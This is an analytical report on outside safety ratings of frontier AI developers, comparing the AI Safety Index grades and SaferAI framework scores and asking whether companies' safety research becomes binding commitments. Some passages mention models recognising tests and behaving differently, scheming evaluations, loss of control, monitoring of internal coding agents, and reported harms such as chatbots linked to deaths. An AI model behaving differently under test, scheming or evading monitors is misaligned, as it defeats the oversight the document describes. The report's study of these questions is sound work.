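# Safety ratings of frontier AI companies and the gap between their researchers' safety work and their leaders' commitments

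## Safety research, safety practices and safety commitments

Safety ratings are scores or grades that outside organisations give to frontier AI developers for how well they manage severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or escaping human control. Frontier developers, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train models at or near the highest current capability. These companies largely set their own rules. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage the risks remain voluntary.

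A company can do good safety research and still get a low safety rating. In July 2025 the non-profit SaferAI scored five frontier developers on risk management, and Google DeepMind came second to last, with 20 percent. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that Google had scored low despite some good safety research because its policies contained few solid commitments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the rating did not cover all of the company's safety efforts. Both statements can be true, since a company can do a lot of safety work without committing to much. Whether a lack of commitments should lower its rating depends on what commitments would add to that work.

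### From a finding to a duty

In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher at a frontier developer writes 200 questions about things that go wrong in a virus laboratory, such as a culture that dies for no obvious reason. Practising virologists answer 40 percent of them correctly, and the company's newest model answers 55 percent. The researcher publishes the test and the scores as a research finding, which other people can check and build on. The finding does not oblige anyone to do anything, so the company could still release the model the next morning.

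Suppose the company's testing team likes the questions and starts asking them of every new model before release. The test is now a practice, something a company does for safety whether or not it has promised to continue. Practices provide the actual protection, but they last only as long as the people who run them have the time and permission. If a rival launches in March and the test takes three weeks, a manager can skip it, and outsiders will probably never know.

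The company now adds to its published policy that it will run the test on every model before release, and that it will hold back any model that beats the virologists until outside testers have tried and failed to get dangerous instructions out of it. A commitment is a published statement of what a company will do, specific enough that an outsider could tell whether the company kept it. This policy qualifies. "We take biological risk seriously" does not, because no event could show that the company had broken it. Skipping the test in March would now mean breaking a promise in view of staff, journalists and raters. The company can still skip it, or it can rewrite the promise the week before, which is harder to condemn and easier to miss.

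A safety commitment becomes a duty when someone outside the company can enforce it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a non-profit that tests AI models, quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A company under that law that skips its own test may have broken the law as well as its own commitment. But the quoted provision leaves much of the framework's content to the company, including its approach to setting thresholds. Because such a law makes a company's written commitments enforceable, it may also give the company's lawyers a reason to put less in writing.

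Not every safety practice should become a commitment, because tests can become less useful over time. Bengio and colleagues describe how benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once many of them score near the top, and how models increasingly recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A company that had committed to one particular set of questions might soon have to run a useless test. It could instead commit to a standard of protection and leave the choice of test open, but outsiders would then find it harder to tell whether it had kept its commitment. Even a careful company would therefore show some gap between its research and its commitments, so the gap alone does not prove bad faith.

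### The documents and the checks

Most of the commitments that raters examine are in a company's safety framework, its published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks are usually built from if-then commitments, in which the company says it will apply certain safeguards if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability.

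The "if" in that sentence is a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. In the version that METR excerpted in December 2025, OpenAI set its "High" threshold for biology at a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI required safeguards before releasing a model at that level. It required them even during development at the "Critical" level, where a model could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's comparable threshold concerned a model that significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons. Company employees ordinarily judge whether help is "meaningful" or "significant". Bengio and colleagues note that these frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically lack explicit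 quantitative limits on risk.

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is published with a model and reports its safety tests. The invented company would report its 55 percent there. The card is evidence of the company's safety practices for that model, but it doesn't commit the company to doing the same for the next one.

In an external evaluation, people from outside the company test the model. In an audit, they check whether the company followed its own rules or whether its safety claims are sound. Biologists who put the 200 questions to the model themselves are carrying out an external evaluation. Auditors would ask whether the company tested the same version that it later released, and whether the people who approved the release had seen the score. A model can do well in an external evaluation while the company ignores its own policy. According to Bengio and colleagues,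 external checks on whether companies comply with their frameworks remain limited, partly because no standardised external audits exist.

### How frameworks began

At first the companies "weren't even writing down their plans", as Campos told Semafor. METR, then under the name ARC Evals, introduced the idea of a written policy in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists what a good one should contain: the findings that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections needed up to that point, the procedures for catching warning signs early, the response if protections fall behind, and some means for others to verify that the company does as it promised. ("Scaling" means making AI systems more capable.)

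METR considered a model that could help build a biological weapon. Its developer would need to make sure that no user could get that help and that no thief could steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. If the developer could not control its users, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even to its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and stop developing further models with that ability until its security improved. For more extreme capabilities, such as the ability to cause human extinction, METR thought that protection might require major advances in basic science, and that a company might promise to pause indefinitely in the meantime. The commitment would then come before the research, the reverse of the order in the invented example.

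Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the pause commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Under this commitment, the company would stop developing or releasing a model if its safeguards fell short of its risks. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms, with stricter requirements at each level. Anthropic hoped that other developers would adopt the same standard and that companies would then compete to solve safety problems, since solving them would allow them to keep scaling.

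METR recognized from the start that competition could also weaken safeguards, because if only the cautious companies slowed down, the incautious ones would pull ahead. It therefore suggested allowing a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards or decline to pause because of what rivals do. Before invoking the clause, the company would have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

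### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI, along with Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

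AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models, including before deployment, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. They also agreed to explain how they would stay within those thresholds and what they would do if they reached one. They "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. They promised to assign people and resources to this work, to be open about how they did it, and to explain what part outsiders play in checking it. Each company's safety framework was due by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

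By the standard of the invented example, some of these promises are commitments and others are closer to intentions. The deadline for publishing a framework is easy to check. The promise not to develop or deploy is strong and has no exception for what rivals do, but each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and others "as appropriate". Signatories may withhold information that would increase risk or disclose sensitive commercial matters to a disproportionate degree. They may also change their approach if they publish their reasons. The commitments are voluntary, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said in the UK government's announcement that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks from original and later signatories, eight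 of which contained conditions for halting development.

### Who decides and who grades

Each step in the invented example depends on different people. The safety researcher can produce the finding more or less alone. To make it a practice, she needs the cooperation of the testing team and of the product teams, who build and ship what customers use and must leave time for it before a launch. Only executives can put it in the company's published policy. The board of directors oversees the executives and can, at least in principle, object or replace them. Leadership here means the executives and directors who decide on releases, budgets and published policy.

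Companies divide authority over risk decisions in different ways. Under NVIDIA's framework, one of those Bengio and colleagues compared, engineering teams handled the lowest levels of model risk, the fourth level required a business unit leader's approval, and the fifth and highest went to an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. Other developers have internal review panels, advisory committees or trusts. Bengio and colleagues observe that leadership commitment and incentives often affect how risk policies operate in practice, so formal approval rules only partly explain how a company manages risk.

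A rater is an outside organisation that scores or grades a company's safety practices. SaferAI scores the risk management that companies set out in their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale dangers from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on a wider range of issues, including present harms and governance. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) says it aims to offset competitive pressure by making safety practices visible and comparable, and to help the public tell genuine safety measures from empty commitments.

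### Two claims to test

Campos's remark about Google suggests a broader claim, that safety research often fails to become commitment. Some recent evidence points that way, although it concerns commitments that companies made and then withdrew, not research that never reached policy. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the same findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have established a durable replacement.

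The claim that there is a gap between companies' safety research and their leaders' commitments can be tested by checking whether a set of published findings appears in later safety frameworks. If most of them appeared within one or two model generations, that would be strong evidence against the claim. It would also be weaker if the companies with the most safety research regularly made the most specific commitments, or if most of the omitted findings were too preliminary to base a rule on.

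Another possible explanation for the gap is that staff and leaders want different things, and the leaders decide. Resignations over safety, or surveys in which researchers ask for stricter limits than their employers accept, would support this explanation. Similar survey answers from both groups, or leaders accepting costly delays at their researchers' request, would count against it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a public letter in July 2026 continued a series of calls by researchers for changes in AI policy. Earlier that month, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body for AI risk in an essay. Both the letter and the essay asked the US government to help start a new safety initiative. This is weak evidence of agreement, because people who sign letters are not a random sample of staff, and a chief executive gives up less by asking a government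 to act than by binding his own company.

A company's safety research might not lead to commitments even if its researchers and executives agree. Both groups might want the same limits but leave them out of the policy because neither is willing to accept them while rivals are not bound by them. In that case, replacing the leaders with researchers would change little.

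## Grades from expert panels: the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's panel grades companies in the AI Safety Index on their testing, the harm their products do, their commitments and the safety research they publish. The index is therefore a natural place to look for a gap between research and commitments. The latest edition the institute lists is the fourth, Summer 2026, which came out in July. Anthropic came first of nine companies with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

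### How the institute arrives at a grade

For this edition the Future of Life Institute used 37 indicators, each covering one aspect of a company's conduct, such as whether outsiders test its models before release. It kept 35 from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and on military use. The indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests that a company has run on its flagship model or has let others run.
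- Current Harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, safeguards against tampering, privacy, incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4) covers the quality of a company's published framework, on criteria that the institute borrowed from SaferAI.
- Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4) covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
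- Information Sharing (10) covers disclosure, voluntary agreements and the company's stance on regulation.

The first two domains mostly exclude promises by design. Risk Assessment covers the assessments a company has carried out, and Current Harms covers demonstrated outcomes. A company that does careful work but commits to little can therefore do well in a third of the index.

The institute chose companies mainly by capability, using a public leaderboard of AI models from 11 April 2026, and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff then gathered evidence up to 3 June from system cards, research papers, policies and news reports. They also emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, and they hold the top five places. xAI did not reply, for the first time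 since the first edition, and fell from fourth to seventh. Careful companies may be more willing to answer surveys, or reviewers may give better grades when they have more evidence. Replying to the survey is also one of the ten indicators under Information Sharing.

Staff arranged the evidence in grading sheets, with an entry for each company under every indicator. For biological and chemical risk, the entry for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lists 350 unreleased questions on virology troubleshooting, similar to the hypothetical test in the previous section. It also lists a set of questions about 52 laboratory protocols, on which an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4 percent. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral in that row read "Not Mentioned".

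Seven reviewers graded the companies from these sheets. Six hold academic posts, among them Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and gave every company one letter in each. The sheets include a scale to keep the reviewers consistent. In Safety Frameworks, a B means a robust framework with defined thresholds and oversight, a C means a basic one that lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance, and an F means no credible framework.

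Reviewers do not grade the indicators separately, and the institute sets no weights within a domain, so a reviewer can base most of a grade on one indicator. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain grades with equal weight. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

### The Summer 2026 grades

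The Future of Life Institute averages letter grades by converting them to numbers on the US grade-point scale. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0 and an A- 3.7, down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. The table shows the results alongside the scores from December 2025.

| Company | Overall | Score | Dec. 2025 | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
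|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
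| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | – | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The top companies' grades have improved since the first edition, which covered six companies in November 2024. According to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, Anthropic got a C and the other five got a D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed. By December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had each reached a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The top three scores have barely moved since then, but lower-ranked companies' scores have changed more: Meta gained 0.22 points, xAI lost 0.52 and DeepSeek lost 0.55. The institute has also changed the indicators and added a reviewer, which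 may explain some of this movement.

A company's overall score can also stay steady while its domain grades change. Anthropic's overall score fell by only 0.01 points between the last two editions, but its Risk Assessment grade fell from B to C+ and its Information Sharing grade from A- to B+. Its grades in the other four domains each rose one step.

The institute appears to round every average down to the next letter. Anthropic's 2.66 gets a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). The institute seems to round the domain grades down too. Anthropic's six domain letters are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, below its reported score. The reported score is higher than the average of the printed letters for all nine companies, which would be unlikely if the institute rounded to the nearest letter. The next table shows both figures, and the overall letter that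 ordinary rounding would give.

| Company | Average of printed domain letters | Reported score | Printed grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 | F | D- |
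| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 | F | F |

Rounding down is a legitimate choice, but two of the institute's main findings depend on it. With ordinary rounding, Anthropic would have a B-, above the C+ that the institute reports as the highest grade. Mistral would be the only company to fail, instead of one each from the United States, China and Europe.

OpenAI's fall from C+ to C also has a lot to do with the cut-off. Its score dropped by 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.30. If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, the overall score would be an average of 42 grades, and changing one grade from B to B- would lower it by 0.3/42, or about 0.007 points. Four such changes would account for the whole drop, and fewer may have been enough because not every reviewer graded every domain. The drop is too small to show that OpenAI became less safe.

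### What the reviewers objected to

The top three companies in Risk Assessment all have a C+. The Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI first, presumably using decimal scores that it does not publish. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks. Another praised Anthropic for testing whether models can do AI research on their own or scheme (pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate).

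The reviewers also found large gaps in the testing of all three. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. In such a trial, people attempt a task with and without the model to measure how much it helps them. Google DeepMind's entry does mention early results from an outside laboratory trial, but part of that entry comes from its report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. Almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its tests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered payment to outside testers. The panel also worried about companies' staff using models before release. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of its external testing relative to this internal use, and it completed the testing after staff had already been using the model widely for some time.

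Five of the nine companies have published a safety framework. Reviewers considered Anthropic's the most detailed, but they complained that the thresholds in all five are rarely quantitative and that executives keep too much discretion. At OpenAI, for example, leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews evidence of risk.

Anthropic's grade in this domain rose from C+ to B- and Meta's from D+ to C-, although the reviewers criticised both companies for weakening their pause commitments. Both had also published new and more detailed documents. Anthropic, for instance, now promises regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. Each reviewer gives one grade for the whole domain, so added detail can outweigh a withdrawn promise, and a higher grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company has made stricter commitments. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each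 got a D- despite having no framework, which should earn an F on the institute's own scale. The reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams.

The Current Harms grade combines test scores with real events. Alibaba Cloud did better on benchmarks than reviewers expected, and both it and Z.ai finished above Meta, which one reviewer marked down over children's safety. xAI failed after reports that its Grok model had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale. Reviewers also considered lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to users' deaths, including one against OpenAI. Several pointed out that models with strong benchmark scores had still caused serious harm in use, so good scores did not reassure reviewers much.

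Grades for Governance and Accountability depended largely on whistleblowing, where the reviewers found that several companies' conduct did not match their policies. The highest grades were in Information Sharing. Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything) and a specification of how its models should behave.

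In the same domain, reviewers contrasted what leaders say in public with what their companies do in politics. They said Hassabis's public messages differed from Google's conduct, calling the company "largely uncooperative on policy". Elon Musk personally supported California's AI safety bill SB 1047, while his company xAI stayed silent on most policy questions. These cases don't fit a simple division between researchers who want limits and leaders who don't. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind but may not decide how Google lobbies.

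### Military use

The new indicator on military use covers how far a company supplies AI for military purposes and its policies and safeguards for doing so. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024 and signed a one-year Pentagon contract worth $200 million within eighteen months. In February 2026 it agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. After public criticism, it added a clause against intentional use for domestic surveillance of people in the United States.

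Google's staff and leaders have openly disagreed over military work. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. In 2018 it also published principles that ruled out work on weapons. It dropped that restriction in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the post defending the change. In April 2026 about 600 employees, many of them from Google DeepMind, signed a letter urging Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, not to deepen the company's work with the Pentagon. The next month, reports confirmed a deal to use Google's Gemini model on classified networks. The 2026 letter is evidence of a split over military work, but its signers may not be typical of the staff, and we can infer little from it about whether they disagree with their leaders over safety frameworks.

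Meta made an exception to its ban in November 2024 and has since worked with Anduril, a defence company, on headsets for soldiers. Mistral earns 10 to 15 percent of its revenue from defence. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". US officials allege that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba support the Chinese military. Z.ai and Alibaba deny it, and DeepSeek has not responded.

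Anthropic refuses to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use. The panel still criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system.

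The reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although the sheets had evidence on all nine companies. Military use seems to have hurt Anthropic's grade little, since its Current Harms grade rose from C+ to B-, the highest in the domain. If all indicators within a domain counted equally, military use would make up one fifty-fourth of the overall score.

### What the institute cannot check

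The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence. Its reviewers often cannot tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just discloses little about them. The institute cannot verify companies' claims, so it assumes that their official reports are truthful. It leaves out some important practices, such as spending on the protection of model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. It also concedes that the index may undervalue safety culture, and that letting experts choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent. Disclosure matters most for the gap between research and commitments, because a company that never publishes its excellent safety research could look much like a company that does none.

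Comparisons between countries are especially difficult. Chinese companies publish few voluntary commitments, perhaps partly because the government sets rules and standards for them to follow. The institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation in each domain but lets them decide how much the regulation should count.

The published edition also contains several mistakes:

- The table gives OpenAI a C, while the text beneath it gives a C+ for the same score of 2.28.
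- The key findings state that no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety. This is true but misleading, as the best grade is a D+.
- The summary of the method refers to eight companies and then names nine. The Future of Life Institute corrected this on its website.
- One entry cites OpenAI's answer to question 44 of a survey that had 35 questions.
- The text attributes to xAI a commitment to military AI "without ideological constraints". In the grading sheets, those are the words of the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth.

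None of these mistakes alters a score. The last is the most serious, because it turns a government official's statement into a company's position.

### Existential Safety and the weight of research

Existential Safety is the weakest domain, with six companies failing and none above a D+. It is also the domain in which the panel considers technical safety research, along with the company's strategy for controlling very capable AI systems, its monitoring of models in internal use, and its support for outside researchers.

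The grades are low mainly because no company had an explicit strategy for keeping future AI systems under control. The Future of Life Institute looked for detailed plans that included clear criteria for halting development. It also found that no company had published a safety plan with a numerical limit on the chance of losing control.

Google DeepMind's safety team published a long technical paper in April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It proposes two lines of defence against a model with harmful aims, one within the model and one in the security of the system around it. The institute says it distinguishes strategies declared by leadership from proposals by safety researchers. It described the paper as the safety team's research agenda and recorded no explicit strategy for the company. This is close to the gap Campos described at Google, where researchers had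 proposed an approach but the company had not promised to follow it. The institute's standard is very high, though. It would ideally like plans that are "highly likely to solve" the central problems of control, and perhaps nobody yet knows enough to write one.

Similarly, research on how to monitor models counts toward the indicator on internal monitoring only if the company also states whether it uses the method or plans to. OpenAI has described a system in which one model reads the conversations and reasoning of its internal coding agents and flags suspicious actions. Anthropic has promised to log all critical AI-development activity and search the logs for problems. It presents its stricter ideas, such as enforcing usage rules against its own staff up to the chief executive, only as recommendations for the whole industry.

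Nevertheless, according to the institute, the top three companies scored higher than the rest only because they had done more research in the area and given more support to outside researchers. OpenAI, for example, committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

Some reviewers doubted that the research would be enough. One objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, because "detection is not prevention" and because looking inside a model reveals little about the setting in which people use it. Another argued that alignment was also inadequate as a main strategy, because in cases of suicide or cyberattack the model may have done harm by being too agreeable or by carrying out a malicious request. Reviewers were also sceptical of monitoring a model's written reasoning,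 since it may not show how the model reached its answer.

Even excellent research could add little to a company's overall score. Technical research is one of four indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights it would make up 1/24 of the total, or about 4 percent, compared with almost 17 percent for Safety Frameworks. Raising the research grade from an F to an A would add 0.17 points (4.0/24). Reviewers choose their own weights, so the real share could be higher. But even if Anthropic's D+ in Existential Safety came entirely from its research, that would account for less than 0.3 of its 2.66 points. A company with very good safety research can therefore get a mediocre grade, and that grade doesn't show that the research failed to influence company policy.

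The index's closest comparison of practices with commitments is the difference between companies' grades for Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks. If companies generally did more than they promised, their framework grades should be lower than their Risk Assessment grades. In Summer 2026, only Google DeepMind fit that pattern, with a C+ for Risk Assessment and a C for its framework. Five companies scored higher on their frameworks, and three had the same grade for both. But in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 grades, five of eight companies scored lower on their frameworks. The pattern reversed in seven months, largely because Risk Assessment grades fell, so neither edition is good evidence of a lasting gap.

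A framework grade also doesn't show whether a company kept its promises. The title of the December edition's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), describes the opposite problem from the one Campos raised. A company can have both problems, promising little and failing to do even that. To tell them apart, a rater would have to score a framework's promises separately from whether the company keeps them.

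## Scoring what safety frameworks promise

SaferAI, the French non-profit that ranked Google DeepMind second to last in July 2025, scores companies only on what they promise in their safety frameworks, not on their research papers or system cards. A company gets no credit for practices its framework leaves out, and its score doesn't drop if it later breaks a promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the twelve companies that published frameworks after the Seoul summit.

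### From 65 criteria to one percentage

SaferAI adapted its 65 criteria from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has named yet, and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and the thresholds and safeguard standards that follow from it.
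- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves, against theft, misuse and loss of control, and the checks on whether they still work.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object, who audits and what the company discloses.

For each criterion, scorers compare the text of the framework with a checklist. A company gets 0 percent if its framework omits the matter, 10 for a bare acknowledgement, 25 for limited information, 50 for a structured approach with important gaps, 75 for substantial detail with minor gaps, 90 for comprehensive detail and 100 for an exemplary treatment. Firm language such as "we will" scores higher than optional language such as "we may consider".

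One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked every score for sound reasoning and consistency between companies. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, and published the supporting quotations, an explanation and suggested improvements for each of the 780 scores. A reader who disagrees with a total can trace it back to the quoted text behind it. Readers can't do this with the AI Safety Index because its underlying grades are confidential.

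One criterion asks whether a company has stated, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, and scores 10 percent. xAI scores 50 percent for setting its line at "more than one hundred deaths" or over $1 billion in damage, whether from a cyberterrorist attack on critical infrastructure or a weapon of mass destruction. After an incident, an outsider could tell whether the damage had crossed xAI's line, but not whether the risk had been "heightened" in Google DeepMind's sense.

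xAI gets no more than 50 percent because it sets no limit for loss of control. Meta gets 75 percent, the highest score, with hardly any numbers. It describes the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area it covers, such as "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long-form fraud and scams".

Two further criteria require companies to state probabilities, and no company scores above 10 percent on either. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what chance of such harm it would accept. A full answer would be something like "less than a 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in damage".

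These three criteria count equally, so Google's 10, 0 and 0 average 3.3 percent. That average makes up 80 percent of the score for setting a limit on risk. That score makes up 35 percent of the analysis dimension, which is a quarter of the total. Each criterion therefore counts for 1/3 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25, or about 2.3 percent, of the total. If Google replaced its vague phrase with a list as specific as Meta's, its score on that criterion would rise by 65 points and its total by 65 × 0.023, or 1.5 points.

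### The scores

Anthropic and OpenAI lead, and no company reaches 50 percent in any dimension.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
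| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of each criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Small differences in the totals mean little. Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable scorers could disagree about whether a passage addresses a criterion "partially" (25 percent) or "moderately" (50 percent). An average criterion carries about 1.5 percent of the weight, so one such disagreement moves a total by 0.4 points. Two or three would erase Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, which is a separate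 reason to treat its third place with caution.

The table also describes documents that companies have since replaced. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's next major version came out in February 2026, after the assessment had closed, and dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally. That change alone would lower Anthropic's total by only 1.6 points even if it lost all its marks for halting development, because that criterion carries 3.25 percent of the weight and Anthropic had half marks on it. SaferAI weights a promise by its importance to risk management and does not consider how much the company would have to give up to keep it.

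### What a score of 54 percent would take

The last row of the table combines the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion. No company has published a framework that matches all of these scores, but one that did would score 54 percent, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues conclude that low scores could reflect what companies choose to adopt more than what is possible.

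In governance, the best available promises would score 75 percent, against a median of 20 percent. Board risk committees, risk officers and internal audits have a long history in banking and aviation, so a company that wants them can copy them. In analysis and evaluation, even the best promises would score only 39 percent. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to defensibly estimate the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon, so the low scores there may reflect gaps in scientific knowledge.

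Ambitious promises are also easier for some companies to make than for others. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). G42 promises annual external audits, and Naver, a South Korean company, promises to test its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. Companies with less capable models may face less pressure to carry out such promises.

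This objection makes little difference to the total. A company that copied promises only from the five frontier developers would still score about 48 percent under SaferAI's weights. The five therefore cannot explain their scores by arguing that other companies' promises are easier to make. They could still argue that a company which accepts one demanding promise may be unable to accept all of them at once, and the 54 percent figure can't rule that out.

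Some low scores bear directly on whether companies turn research into commitments. Nine of the twelve companies score zero for promising to look for risks that nobody has identified yet, and the other three score at most 10 percent. Methods for finding such risks exist, but Stelling and colleagues observe that companies have generally not included them in their frameworks. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of dangers. OpenAI's first framework included a workstream for new categories of risk, but OpenAI later removed the workstream.

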